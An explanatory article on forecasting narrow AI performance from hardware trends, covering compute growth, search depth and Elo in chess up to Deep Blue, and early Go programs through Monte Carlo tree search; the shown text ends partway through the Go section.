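# How well hardware trends predict gains on narrow AI tasks

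## What a forecast from hardware claims and how it is measured

A hardware forecast uses the expected growth of computing power to predict how well computers will perform a task, or when they will reach a given level. Forecasters have applied the method mostly to narrow tasks, which are single activities with a clear score, such as playing chess or Go, predicting next week's temperatures or the folded shapes of proteins, and more recently solving sets of mathematics and coding problems. Hardware is an attractive proxy for overall progress because it has improved at a roughly predictable pace for decades, while nobody can predict when new programming ideas will come.

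In AI, "compute" means the number of operations a program performs, though the unit varies. Chess programmers count the positions a program examines, some Go programmers count simulated games, and people who train neural networks count arithmetic operations.

### The links of the forecast

The forecast depends on several links, and each can break on its own. Price-performance is the compute that a dollar buys. Multiplying it by spending gives the compute available to a program:

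compute = price-performance × spending

A curve relates compute to performance, and its slope is the performance gained for each tenfold increase in compute. Programmers also find better methods, which shift the curve so that the same compute gives better performance. This shift is usually called algorithmic progress.

People tend to state these forecasts in terms of chips, which makes it easy to overlook spending, the larger source of recent growth in AI compute. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar (3.5 × 1.49) gives about 5.2, close to the growth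 in compute, although the periods differ and the match is partly luck. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in compute.

A program can therefore improve suddenly with no change in hardware. If a team spends ten times as much as anyone before it, its program immediately moves tenfold along the curve. Price-performance growth alone, at 49 percent a year, would take almost six years to produce the same increase. Someone who plots only scores against dates will see a discontinuity, meaning a jump above the earlier trend, and can express its size in years of progress at the old rate. The plot does not show whether chips, money or methods produced the jump.

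Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated the cost of chess and Go systems over time. Chess costs peaked with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and then fell. Go costs jumped in 2008, when MoGo's developers moved the program onto supercomputers, and again to a new peak in 2016 with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. MoGo's developers had also just adopted a new search method that scales well to many processors, so the change of method helped cause the 2008 jump in spending.

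Thompson and colleagues also compare the hardware of AlphaGo with that of Deep Blue. They estimate that processors had become about 100 times better between the two systems and that AlphaGo used about 75 times as many, giving it about 7,500 times the computing power. The count for AlphaGo is rough and may be too low. Still, a forecaster in 1997 who predicted the improvement in processors perfectly but assumed the same number of them would have missed the factor of 75.

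### Price-performance today

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates from AI chip sales that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of the chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. The result rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Bit-operations weight each arithmetic operation by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so that chips of different precision can be compared on one scale. At the fitted rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold in 5.8 years.

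The series covers only twelve quarters, and growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who fitted a line in mid-2024 would have expected little growth. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* estimates slower growth for graphics processors, the chips that most neural networks run on, with price-performance doubling every 2.46 years and rising tenfold in 8.2 years.

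Chips also vary widely around the average. The best chip in the sales data, one of Google's, offers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, more than twice the average for late 2025. Part of that advantage exists only because Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, and Nvidia's at what Nvidia charges its customers.

All of these figures are peak speeds from specification sheets. The speed a program gets from a chip also depends on memory, networking and software, and can be much lower. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a finding from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A forecaster has to choose between such measures before predicting performance.

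### How better methods move the curve

An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter describes algorithmic progress as a leftward shift of the line that plots capability against training compute. With a better method, a program reaches the same capability with less compute, say a third as much. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain, here a factor of three, and it equals the compute the old method would have needed to do as well. Forecasters can use it to combine hardware and methods in a single quantity.

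The sum is exact only if the old and new lines are parallel, and they may not be. The essay describes an experiment comparing two neural network designs, the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. The new method had therefore made the line steeper, and its benefit depended on how much compute the user had. In a case like this, it makes little sense to divide the progress between hardware and ideas, because each raised the value of the other.

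The author's own best guess is that software improves training efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. This includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. The evidence is thin, and the error bars on published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. If the guess is roughly right, price-performance is the smallest factor in the forecast for language models, although it is the best measured.

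New methods can cause jumps too. Sometimes there is already a good deal of compute that current programs cannot use well, which people call a hardware overhang. A new method that can use it may then improve performance all at once.

### Search, plies and the cost of looking ahead

Compute should matter in games because of how programs search for moves. A classical chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. These sequences form a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for every legal move. A ply is one move by one player, so what chess players call a move (White plays, Black replies) is two plies. The branching factor, which is the number of legal moves in a position, averages roughly 35 in chess and 250 in Go.

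If the branching factor is b and the program follows every branch to a depth of d plies, it must evaluate b^d positions. Thompson and colleagues give the example of ten moves per position, where four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six plies to 1,000,000. With 35 moves per position, each extra ply multiplies the search time by 35. A machine that evaluates a million chess positions a second would then need about a second and a half for four plies, 53 seconds for five, half an hour for six and 18 hours for seven.

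Turning the formula round gives the depth that a budget C buys, if C counts positions:

d = log C / log b

If a program searches every possible move, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of depth, about 0.65 of a ply in chess and 0.42 in Go. Real programs skip much of the tree, so each further ply still multiplies the compute needed, but by a smaller factor, often much smaller.

Predicting playing strength from search depth requires a separate assumption. If each extra ply added the same amount of strength, strength would rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the arithmetic of search trees doesn't guarantee equal gains. A program that evaluates positions poorly may gain a great deal from another ply or hardly anything, and this has to be measured by playing games.

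### Training compute and test-time compute

A program that only searches uses nearly all its compute during play. This is test-time compute, the compute a program uses each time it chooses a move or answers a question. A program that learns also needs training compute, which its makers use once, before deploying it. The two come from different budgets and need not grow at the same rate, so a forecast stated only in terms of "compute" is incomplete.

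Separating training compute from the compute used to run the trained program takes some care when the program searches while it learns. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained copies of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself, on two small games, Connect Four and Pentago. They defined training compute as the product of the number of training steps, the new data needed per step, the search steps per move, and the compute needed for one pass through the neural network. Search during practice games therefore counts as training compute, although the program searches the same way in a real match.

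For Pentago, they also wanted a very strong opponent as a benchmark. They took their best trained agent, let it search ten times as many steps per move, and gave it perfect moves for the early part of the game. The extra search raised test-time compute tenfold but did not change training compute.

Researchers can study training by itself by holding the search constant. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) fixed it at 300 steps per move in both training and play. This stops one agent from winning simply because it searched more steps, but test-time compute still varies because a larger network performs more operations at every step.

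### Elo ratings and playing strength

For two-player games the standard measure of performance is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised for chess. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d, the formula for the stronger player is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50 percent. With a gap of 200 points, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76 percent, and with a gap of 400 points it is about 91 percent. Draws count as half a win, so the expected score can be higher than the chance of winning. For example, a player who wins 60, draws 32 and loses 8 of a hundred games also scores 76 percent.

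Elo ratings predict results only from the difference between players' ratings, so giving every player 500 extra points would change no prediction. A rating has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it, which makes it hard to measure a trend over fifty years. Thompson and colleagues used games between computers and humans up to 2006 and games between computers after that, because by then programs had surpassed human players. For Go, they inferred each program's rank from its opponents' ranks and the handicap stones (extra stones the weaker side places at the start), then converted ranks to Elo points with a table from the European Go Federation. Any error in linking the pools or converting the ranks affects the slope of the trend.

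Behind the Elo formula is a simpler one, the Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has a strength γ (gamma) and expects to score a share of the points equal to their share of the combined strength:

expected score of i against j = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

A player with three times the opponent's strength scores, on average, three points out of four. Strength γ and rating r express the same quantity on two scales, related by γ = 10^(r/400), so a 400-point difference in rating is a tenfold difference in strength.

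Now suppose that a program's rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its compute, by s points per tenfold. Then r = s · log10(C) plus a constant, and substituting this into the definition of strength gives:

γ ∝ C^(s/400)

If Elo rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, playing strength follows a power law in compute. Neumann and Gros point out that researchers have sometimes missed a power law in their data because they plotted Elo. A slope of 200 points per tenfold increase gives an exponent of 0.5, so strength grows with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies strength by about 3.2, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by ten. Thompson and colleagues describe the returns in chess and Go as linear gains from exponentially growing compute, which is the same relationship when gains are measured in Elo.

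The line also levels off, at least in games with a best possible result. In Connect Four, which ordinary software can solve, the ratings of Neumann and Gros's agents flattened once they came within about ten points of a perfect player's rating.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A program stands 300 points below the human champion. Its rating rises 200 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and its compute grows 40 percent a year. The logarithm of 1.4 is 0.146, so the program gains 0.146 × 200, or about 29 points a year, and closes the gap in about ten years. In general:

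years = gap / (slope × log10(1 + yearly growth))

With a slope of 150 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain drops to 22 points a year and the program takes about fourteen years to catch the champion, even though hardware improves at the same rate. The program needs 100 times its present compute at this slope, compared with 32 times at the higher one. Both slopes are plausible for a board game. Thompson and colleagues fitted slopes of a little over 240 to the records of chess and Go, and the Deep Blue team had planned with 200.

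Uncertainty about growth also affects the forecast. The last three rows of the table keep the invented gap and a slope of 200, but assume a team with a fixed budget, so its compute grows at the same rate as price-performance. The three rates are the central value and the two ends of the interval in Epoch AI's estimate.

| Slope (points per tenfold) | Growth of compute per year | Points gained per year | Years to close 300 points |
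|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 29 | 10.3 |
| 150 | 40% | 22 | 13.7 |
| 200 | 36% | 27 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 49% | 35 | 8.7 |
| 200 | 66% | 44 | 6.8 |

The same calculation can include changes in method and budget. At 200 points per tenfold increase in compute and 40 percent growth a year, a new method that halves the compute a program needs adds 60 points, as much as two years of hardware growth. If instead a sponsor multiplies the budget by ten at the end of the third year, the program, which has already gained 88 points, gains another 200 at once. It passes the champion about five months later, almost seven years ahead of the forecast, even though chip prices have followed their trend throughout.

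## Chess to 1997: search depth, machine speed and forecasts of a computer champion

Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in a match in February 1996 and lost the rematch in May 1997. By then people had been predicting a computer champion for forty years. Some just named a date, while others measured how much strength a program gained from extra speed and worked out how fast a computer would have to be to become champion.

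### Alpha-beta search

A chess program scores each position at the end of its search, for instance by counting the pieces, and then works backwards to the current position. At its own turns it takes the move with the highest score, and at its opponent's turns it assumes the reply with the lowest. Programmers call this procedure minimax. Alpha-beta search finds the same move but skips positions that can't change the choice.

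Suppose a program playing White has three legal moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program looks two plies ahead. The scores are White's advantage in pawns.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −3 | skipped | skipped | −3 or lower |
| C | +4 | 0 | skipped | 0 or lower |

1. The program examines all three replies to A. Black would choose the one that leaves White only a pawn ahead, so A is worth +1.
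2. After B, Black's first reply wins a knight and leaves White at −3. The other two replies could only make B worse, and it is already worse than A, so the program drops it.
3. After C, the first reply leaves White at +4, which settles nothing because Black may have something better. The second leaves White at 0. C is now worth 0 at most, and the program drops it too.

The program has examined six of the nine positions. It would have needed only five if it had tried Black's best reply to C first. If it had taken the moves in the order B, C, A, each would have looked better than the last and it would have examined all nine, assuming the skipped replies are no better for Black than the ones shown.

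In deeper trees the saving is enormous. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains it through refutations. To reject a bad move, a program needs just one good reply to it, but to be sure that the reply works it has to examine all of its own answers. Levels with one move therefore alternate with levels where it tries every move. If the moves come in the best order, a search of d plies (with d even) examines

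2 × b^(d/2) − 1

end positions instead of b^d. For three moves and two plies this gives the five positions of the example. With 38 moves per position, a full four-ply search covers about 2.1 million positions and a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search covers 2,887.

Real programs order their moves well enough to get most of the possible benefit of pruning. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38 without pruning and by about six, roughly the square root of 38, with it. With pruning, a tenfold increase in speed therefore adds about 1.3 plies, twice as many as without it. A machine that examines a billion positions a second can search 1.8 × 10^11 positions in three minutes, a typical allowance for a tournament move. That is enough for seven plies without pruning and fourteen and a half with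 it.

Programs also need to avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange of pieces, when the count of material is misleading. They therefore follow sequences of captures until the position is quiet, a method called quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually requires searching two to four times as many positions, while four more plies can require a thousand times as many, so the change of method improved play as much as a speed-up of several hundred times.

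### The Belle experiments

The first people to relate playing strength to computer speed compared different programs on different computers, but a faster machine often ran a better program as well. Running the same program on two machines gives a cleaner comparison. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) report in *Deep Blue System Overview* that Chess 4.5, a leading program of the 1970s, played more than 200 rating points (one class) better on a supercomputer than on its regular machine, which was ten times slower.

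Ken Thompson of Bell Labs (not Neil Thompson, who led the study of chess and Go costs) measured the effect of search depth using Belle, a machine with special-purpose chess circuits that he had built with Joe Condon. He had versions of Belle that differed only in how many plies they searched play each other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the designs of two such experiments. In the first, which Thompson published in 1982, each version from three to seven plies played 20 games against the version one ply deeper, for a total of 100 games. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, with no sign of a decline at greater depths. In the second, which Condon and Thompson published in 1983, versions searching four to nine plies all played one another, with 20 games per pairing and 300 in total. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply, and gains seemed to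 shrink slightly from six plies onwards.

A 20-game match gives only a rough estimate of the difference in strength. If the deeper version scores 15 points out of 20, the Elo formula gives it a lead of about 190 Elo points, but by Heinz's method the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 480. Heinz re-analysed all the published self-play experiments up to 1997 and concluded that none of them measured the differences in strength reliably.

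Hsu, Campbell and Hoane write that the Belle results showed a serious tapering of gains beyond eight plies, but that this tapering didn't appear when faster machines were built. Deep Thought, which Hsu's team had begun at Carnegie Mellon University, played well above the level that the Belle curve predicted for its speed. Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon machine, also exceeded the prediction, but by less. The three researchers guess that Belle's design may not have suited higher speeds, that later programs searched more selectively, or that deep searches may need different chess knowledge. All of these explanations involve changes of method. A forecaster who relied on Belle's flattening curve would therefore have been too pessimistic, but the later machines' results don't establish that greater depth alone kept improving play at the old rate.

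Programmers adopted the rule of thumb that each extra ply of search added 200 rating points, and they looked for faster computers. They had some encouragement from Belle, which won the 1980 computer world championship after a play-off against Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that tried to pick promising moves instead of searching widely (*Computer Chess and Search*).

### Forecasts that named a date

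Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Simon had delivered the paper as a speech on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967. In 1966 the best program had only just reached the level of a weak amateur, and Simon and Newell were wrong by twenty-nine and a half years. In the passage, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints, they based the prediction on existing programs and the pace of research. They gave no estimate of computer speed, so nobody can say how much of the error came from misjudging computers and how much from misjudging chess.

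In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7, as *Chess and Informatics* records. The researchers' error is more striking because the computer had to beat only a strong master, not the world champion. In 1984 Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although the program was comparably strong on paper. He knew the typical weaknesses of computers and exploited them.

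In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Forecasters then became too optimistic. In February 1990 Compute! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery had predicted a computer would be world champion within four years.

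The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closest on the date. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reports that his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* predicted that a computer would defeat the champion by 1998. Kurzweil later described asking how many moves ahead a program must look to play like a champion and projecting the growth of computing power, which is roughly a hardware forecast. One accurate date is weak evidence for the method, because an error in the estimated search depth can cancel an error in the projected growth of speed.

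Hans Moravec, a roboticist often mentioned alongside Kurzweil, published his chess curve only after the match. *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998) plots machine ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997 and emphasises a ten-millionfold increase in the move sequences that machines could explore. These numbers imply a gain of about 270 points per tenfold increase, but that includes the effects of everything else that improved over those forty years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) attributes only about half of chess progress to hardware, though its estimates are very noisy.

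Moravec also used Deep Blue to test his estimate of the brain's computing power. In a 1998 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he scaled up from the retina to estimate a whole brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he derived that fraction from the match result. Before 1997, someone using the full brain estimate would have predicted that winning required a machine about thirty times as powerful as Deep Blue.

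### Forecasts from a measured slope

In October 1990 Hsu's team published a forecast that Deep Thought's successor would play at a level of 3400, 500 points above Kasparov's record, if the observed relation between speed and strength held. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and had a performance rating a little above 2600. The successor, which some of the team were designing at IBM, would examine more than a billion. The predicted gain can be reconstructed from these speeds. If each extra ply requires a sixfold increase in speed, a 1,333-fold increase adds four plies, and at 200 points per ply that makes 800 points. The team thought that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger and that their other improvements would let it win, "perhaps as soon as 1992."

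Kasparov disagreed. He told them that a machine with that speed might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the best players would learn to exploit a computer's special weaknesses. He was objecting to the inference from a machine's speed to its results against a champion, and testing machines against each other could not have answered that objection.

In *Speculation*, Robinson (1995) starts from the machines of 1990 and considers what engineers could build within five years. Robinson assumes chips about 30 times as fast and a further factor of 250 from running many processors in parallel, for a total of 3.75 billion positions a second. To account for diminishing returns, Robinson allows only 40 points per doubling above a rating of 2500. About thirteen doublings then give a rating of about 3000. The 200-points-per-ply rule would have given 3500 for the same machine.

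By 1995 Hsu, Campbell and Hoane had made a more cautious calculation of their own. Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought in an exhibition match in 1989, when he was about 350 points stronger. They thought he might play another 200 points above the machine if he had studied its games, so they set the gap at 550 points. Closing it would take three more plies, each requiring a sixfold increase in speed. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second, so they concluded that a machine would need to search at least 150 million a second to draw level with Kasparov.

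The interim machine Deep Thought 2 had already provided a small test of the estimate that each extra ply adds 200 rating points. It searched 3 to 5 million positions a second, which should have brought it 160 to 220 points closer to Kasparov. The team estimated that it still trailed him by about 200 points, a gain of 150. It also had more chess knowledge and new software, so the gain from speed alone was presumably smaller.

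In 1995, C. J. Tan, who managed the Deep Blue project, gave a lower planning figure of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed (quoted by Neil Thompson and colleagues). This figure is easy to confuse with 200 points per ply. The table converts the different estimates to one unit, assuming that each additional ply requires a sixfold increase in speed.

| Slope | As stated | Points per tenfold |
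|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | 246 per ply | 316 |
| Belle, 1983 | 217 per ply | 279 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | 200 per ply | 257 |
| Tan, 1995 | 200 per tenfold | 200 |
| Robinson, above 2500 | 40 per doubling | 133 |

The gains predicted by the highest and lowest of these slopes differ by about 550 points over the thousandfold speed-up that the team wanted, as much as the whole gap that Hsu, Campbell and Hoane wanted to close.

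### What Deep Blue did

Deep Blue had 480 chess chips in 1997. Each could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, for a theoretical maximum of about a billion positions a second, but parallel processors lose time to waiting and duplicated work. Hsu gives a sustained speed of 200 million positions a second. The basic search reached about 12 plies, and the program followed forcing lines to about 40 plies. Ken Thompson later recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that had put world-class play at 12 or 13 plies.

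Kasparov won the 1996 match against Deep Blue 4–2. The score was level after four games, and then he identified the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5, though Neil Thompson and colleagues date its victory to 1996. The 1997 machine was about twice as fast, but the team had also given its chips far more chess knowledge and made it possible to adjust the importance of each feature between games, which they did during the match. Hsu says more software work could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team chose to spend the effort on chess knowledge.

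| Forecast | Stated date or rating | Hardware assumption | Error against May 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Champion by November 1967 | None | 29.5 years too early |
| Levy's opponents, 1968 | Computer beats Levy by 1978 | None | Lost; Levy still beat a top program in 1984 |
| Adams, 1990 | Champion by early 1994 | None | About 3 years too early |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Champion beaten by 1998 | Continued exponential growth | Correct, by a year |
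| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Rating of 3400, win perhaps in 1992 | 1 billion positions a second | 5 years too early, with a fifth of the speed |
| Robinson | Rating near 3000 by about 1995 | 3.75 billion positions a second | Deep Blue had a nineteenth of the speed two years later |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1995 | Level with Kasparov, no date | At least 150 million positions a second | Won by one point at 200 million |

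Recalculating the slope-based forecasts with Deep Blue's actual speed separates errors about hardware from errors about how much speed raises a rating. On the 1990 assumptions, 200 million positions a second gives a rating of about 3220, roughly 320 points above Kasparov's record. A player with that lead should score 5.2 points in six games, but Deep Blue scored 3.5. On the 1995 assumptions, the lead shrinks to about 30 points and the expected score to 3.3. Robinson's slope gives a rating of about 2850, roughly Kasparov's own. The 1990 forecast therefore expected the speed too early and overestimated how much it would help against Kasparov.

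Six games are too few to compare Deep Blue and Kasparov precisely. If Kasparov had drawn one of the games he lost, the match would have been tied. As AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out, Deep Blue's win doesn't show that it had the higher rating. In the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the best machine rating didn't pass the best human rating until 2006. By that measure, a forecast that a machine would have the higher rating by 1998 would have been eight years early.

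### Diminishing returns and self-play

Most people who worked on chess programs expected the gain from an extra ply to shrink eventually, but for a long time nobody could demonstrate it. In 1997 Andreas Junghanns, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues had their program The Turk play 480 games against itself, 80 for each step from three plies to nine. An extra ply was worth about 200 points on average, and from six plies onwards the deeper version's scores went up. They still believed that returns were diminishing, and argued that chess programs make so many errors, in such long games, that the deeper version gets plenty of chances to win anyway. For other evidence, they had programs search about 1,000 positions and noted when a deeper search changed the preferred move. Heinz, who summarises the attempts to demonstrate diminishing returns, was not convinced that this evidence would survive statistical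 testing.

In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies and recorded how often each further ply produced a new best move. Between 9 and 14 plies the rate stayed at about 15 to 17 percent. Heinz repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, and still found about 15 percent at 16 plies. This suggests that deep searches still find moves that shallower ones miss, but it is poor evidence about playing strength, because a new move counts the same whether it wins the game or is better by a hundredth of a pawn.

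Heinz then ran self-play on a much larger scale. He used Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, and played 14,650 games in seven matches, each between versions whose search depths differed by one ply, from 5 plies up to 12. Each match had between 1,050 and 3,000 games, since he had estimated that he would need at least 1,000 to detect a decline. He first had two identical versions play 2,500 games to check that the openings were fair, and White scored 51.4 percent.

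Fritz gained 169 Elo points from the seventh ply. The next five plies added steadily less, at 137, 118, 112, 101 and 84 points. Extrapolating from the average gain in the first two matches would have predicted about 820 points from those five plies, but Fritz gained 552. Heinz was 95 percent confident that the gains above eight plies were smaller than those from the sixth and seventh, though he couldn't determine the exact shape of the decline.

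The deeper version lost about 11 percent of games throughout, while its wins fell from 56 to 36 percent and its draws rose from 31 to 52 percent. Chess games between strong players tend to end in draws, which pull the measured rating difference towards zero, so some of the decline may come from the nature of chess rather than from the search. The decline matters for a forecast either way, because a world championship match is also played between two strong players. Heinz tested only Fritz, with its usual selective search switched on, so a ply for Fritz is not quite equivalent to a ply for Belle.

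A more general objection to all of these experiments is that a program's gain against a copy of itself may not carry over to other opponents. The two copies share the same knowledge and blind spots and differ only in search depth. The deeper one sees nearly everything its opponent sees, plus a little more, so these experiments should exaggerate the value of depth. A person, however, can win through a gap in the program's knowledge that an extra ply doesn't close. In his slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu called Deep Thought a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, because in a match a human opponent has time to find such gaps and return to them.

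The direct evidence on the size of this bias is mixed. Belle's self-play slopes of 279 and 316 points per tenfold increase in computing power are well above Tan's planning figure of 200, and above the 242 that Neil Thompson and colleagues found across the history of chess programs. Yet Hsu, Campbell and Hoane say that later games against other machines and people confirmed Belle's basic slope of about 200 points per ply. They don't provide those games, and the programs were improving at the same time, which would tend to hide any exaggeration from self-play.

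Self-play bias and diminishing returns can both explain why Deep Blue only just won. Deep Blue's speed would have given it a rating near 2890 if each ply beyond Deep Thought's depth had added about 90 points, as the last two did for Fritz, instead of 200. That is almost exactly Kasparov's record on the scale Hsu's team used in 1990. The 1995 calculation reached nearly the same result by keeping the full 200 points per ply and allowing Kasparov 200 points for preparation. Another tenfold increase in speed would add about 115 points under the first correction and about 257 under the second. IBM never tested these predictions, since Deep Blue didn't play Kasparov again.

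## Go from 1970 to 2017: tree search, neural networks and what was forecast

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing Go program after a few months of practice. Computers had become fast enough for championship chess, but the same speed hardly helped them at Go. Speed began to help more about ten years later, when programmers found a new way to search. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

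### Why the chess method failed

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has 200 to 250 legal moves. Even with perfectly ordered alpha-beta search, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 15, compared with six in chess. A tenfold increase in speed therefore adds only about 0.8 of a ply, compared with 1.3 in chess. The New York Times reported in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) that a pruned search of 14 plies would cover about 10^16 positions. A Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one move this way.

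Judging the positions at the end of the search was an even bigger problem. A chess program gets a usable score by counting pieces, but a Go program can't rely on counting the territory each side seems to hold, because a single stone may turn a large enclosure into a captured one. The outcome depends on which groups of stones are "alive" (safe from capture), which experts recognise from years of experience. Without a reliable score, looking further ahead only gives a program more positions it can't rank.

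David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the time, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game. His program recognised about 1,100 patterns and some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, and used them to pick five or ten moves worth considering. Its strength depended mainly on how much Go knowledge Fotland could write down, and a faster computer mostly applied the same knowledge faster.

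### A stone a year

As amateur Go players improve, their ranks count down to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so people also measure strength in stones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, equates one dan rank on the online server KGS with about 230 Elo points. A player with that lead wins 79 percent of games.

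Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year over the three decades to 2013. The early evidence is thin, and much of it consists of estimates by Fotland and contributors to the Go wiki Sensei's Library. Fotland warned that the data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

Handicap matches provide some harder evidence. Until 2000, the winner of an annual computer tournament, the Ing Cup, went on to play young trainees of about 6 dan, with larger prizes for winning at smaller handicaps. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell by slightly less than a stone a year on average. It fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change over another three. The organisers set handicaps two stones apart, which hid smaller gains, and Grace found no convenient source for the hardware or thinking time. Protecting the huge lead that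 13 extra stones provide is also not quite the same task as winning an even game.

Ratings on the KGS server are more reliable because programs played many games there against people. The program Zen gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. But programmers could use any hardware and tended to bring more of it to important competitions, so the trend reflects both better programs and more hardware. Matches without a handicap against strong players remained rare. In 2014 Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a leading German amateur, lost one game to the program Crazy Stone but won their match. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, no stronger player had agreed before then to a serious match with a program without a handicap.

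### Monte Carlo tree search

Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, published an early form of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, as did Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. The program plays the game out to the end many times with quick, mostly random moves and counts the wins. Finished games are easy to score, so the method doesn't need a formula for judging unfinished positions.

It builds a tree of moves as it goes. Each pass is called a simulation and has four steps:

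1. **Selection.** The program starts at the current position and moves down the tree it has built so far. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of w/n + c × √(ln N / n). Here n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, w is how many of them the player to move won, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant that the programmer chooses.
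2. **Expansion.** On reaching the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position to it.
3. **Simulation.** It plays quick moves for both sides from there until the game ends. Programmers call this a rollout or playout.
4. **Updating.** It adds the result to the counts for every move on the path.

The first term of the formula favours moves that have won often. The second is a bonus for moves with few trials, and it grows slowly as N rises, so the program never permanently abandons a move. This version of the formula is called UCT. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move it has tried most often.

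The numbers in this example are invented. A program has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves, and c is 0.5.

| Move | Simulations | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

Move A has the best record, but the program tries B next because it has less information about B. If B loses that game, its total drops to 0.71 and the program returns to A. If B wins, its total rises to 0.76 and the program tries B again.

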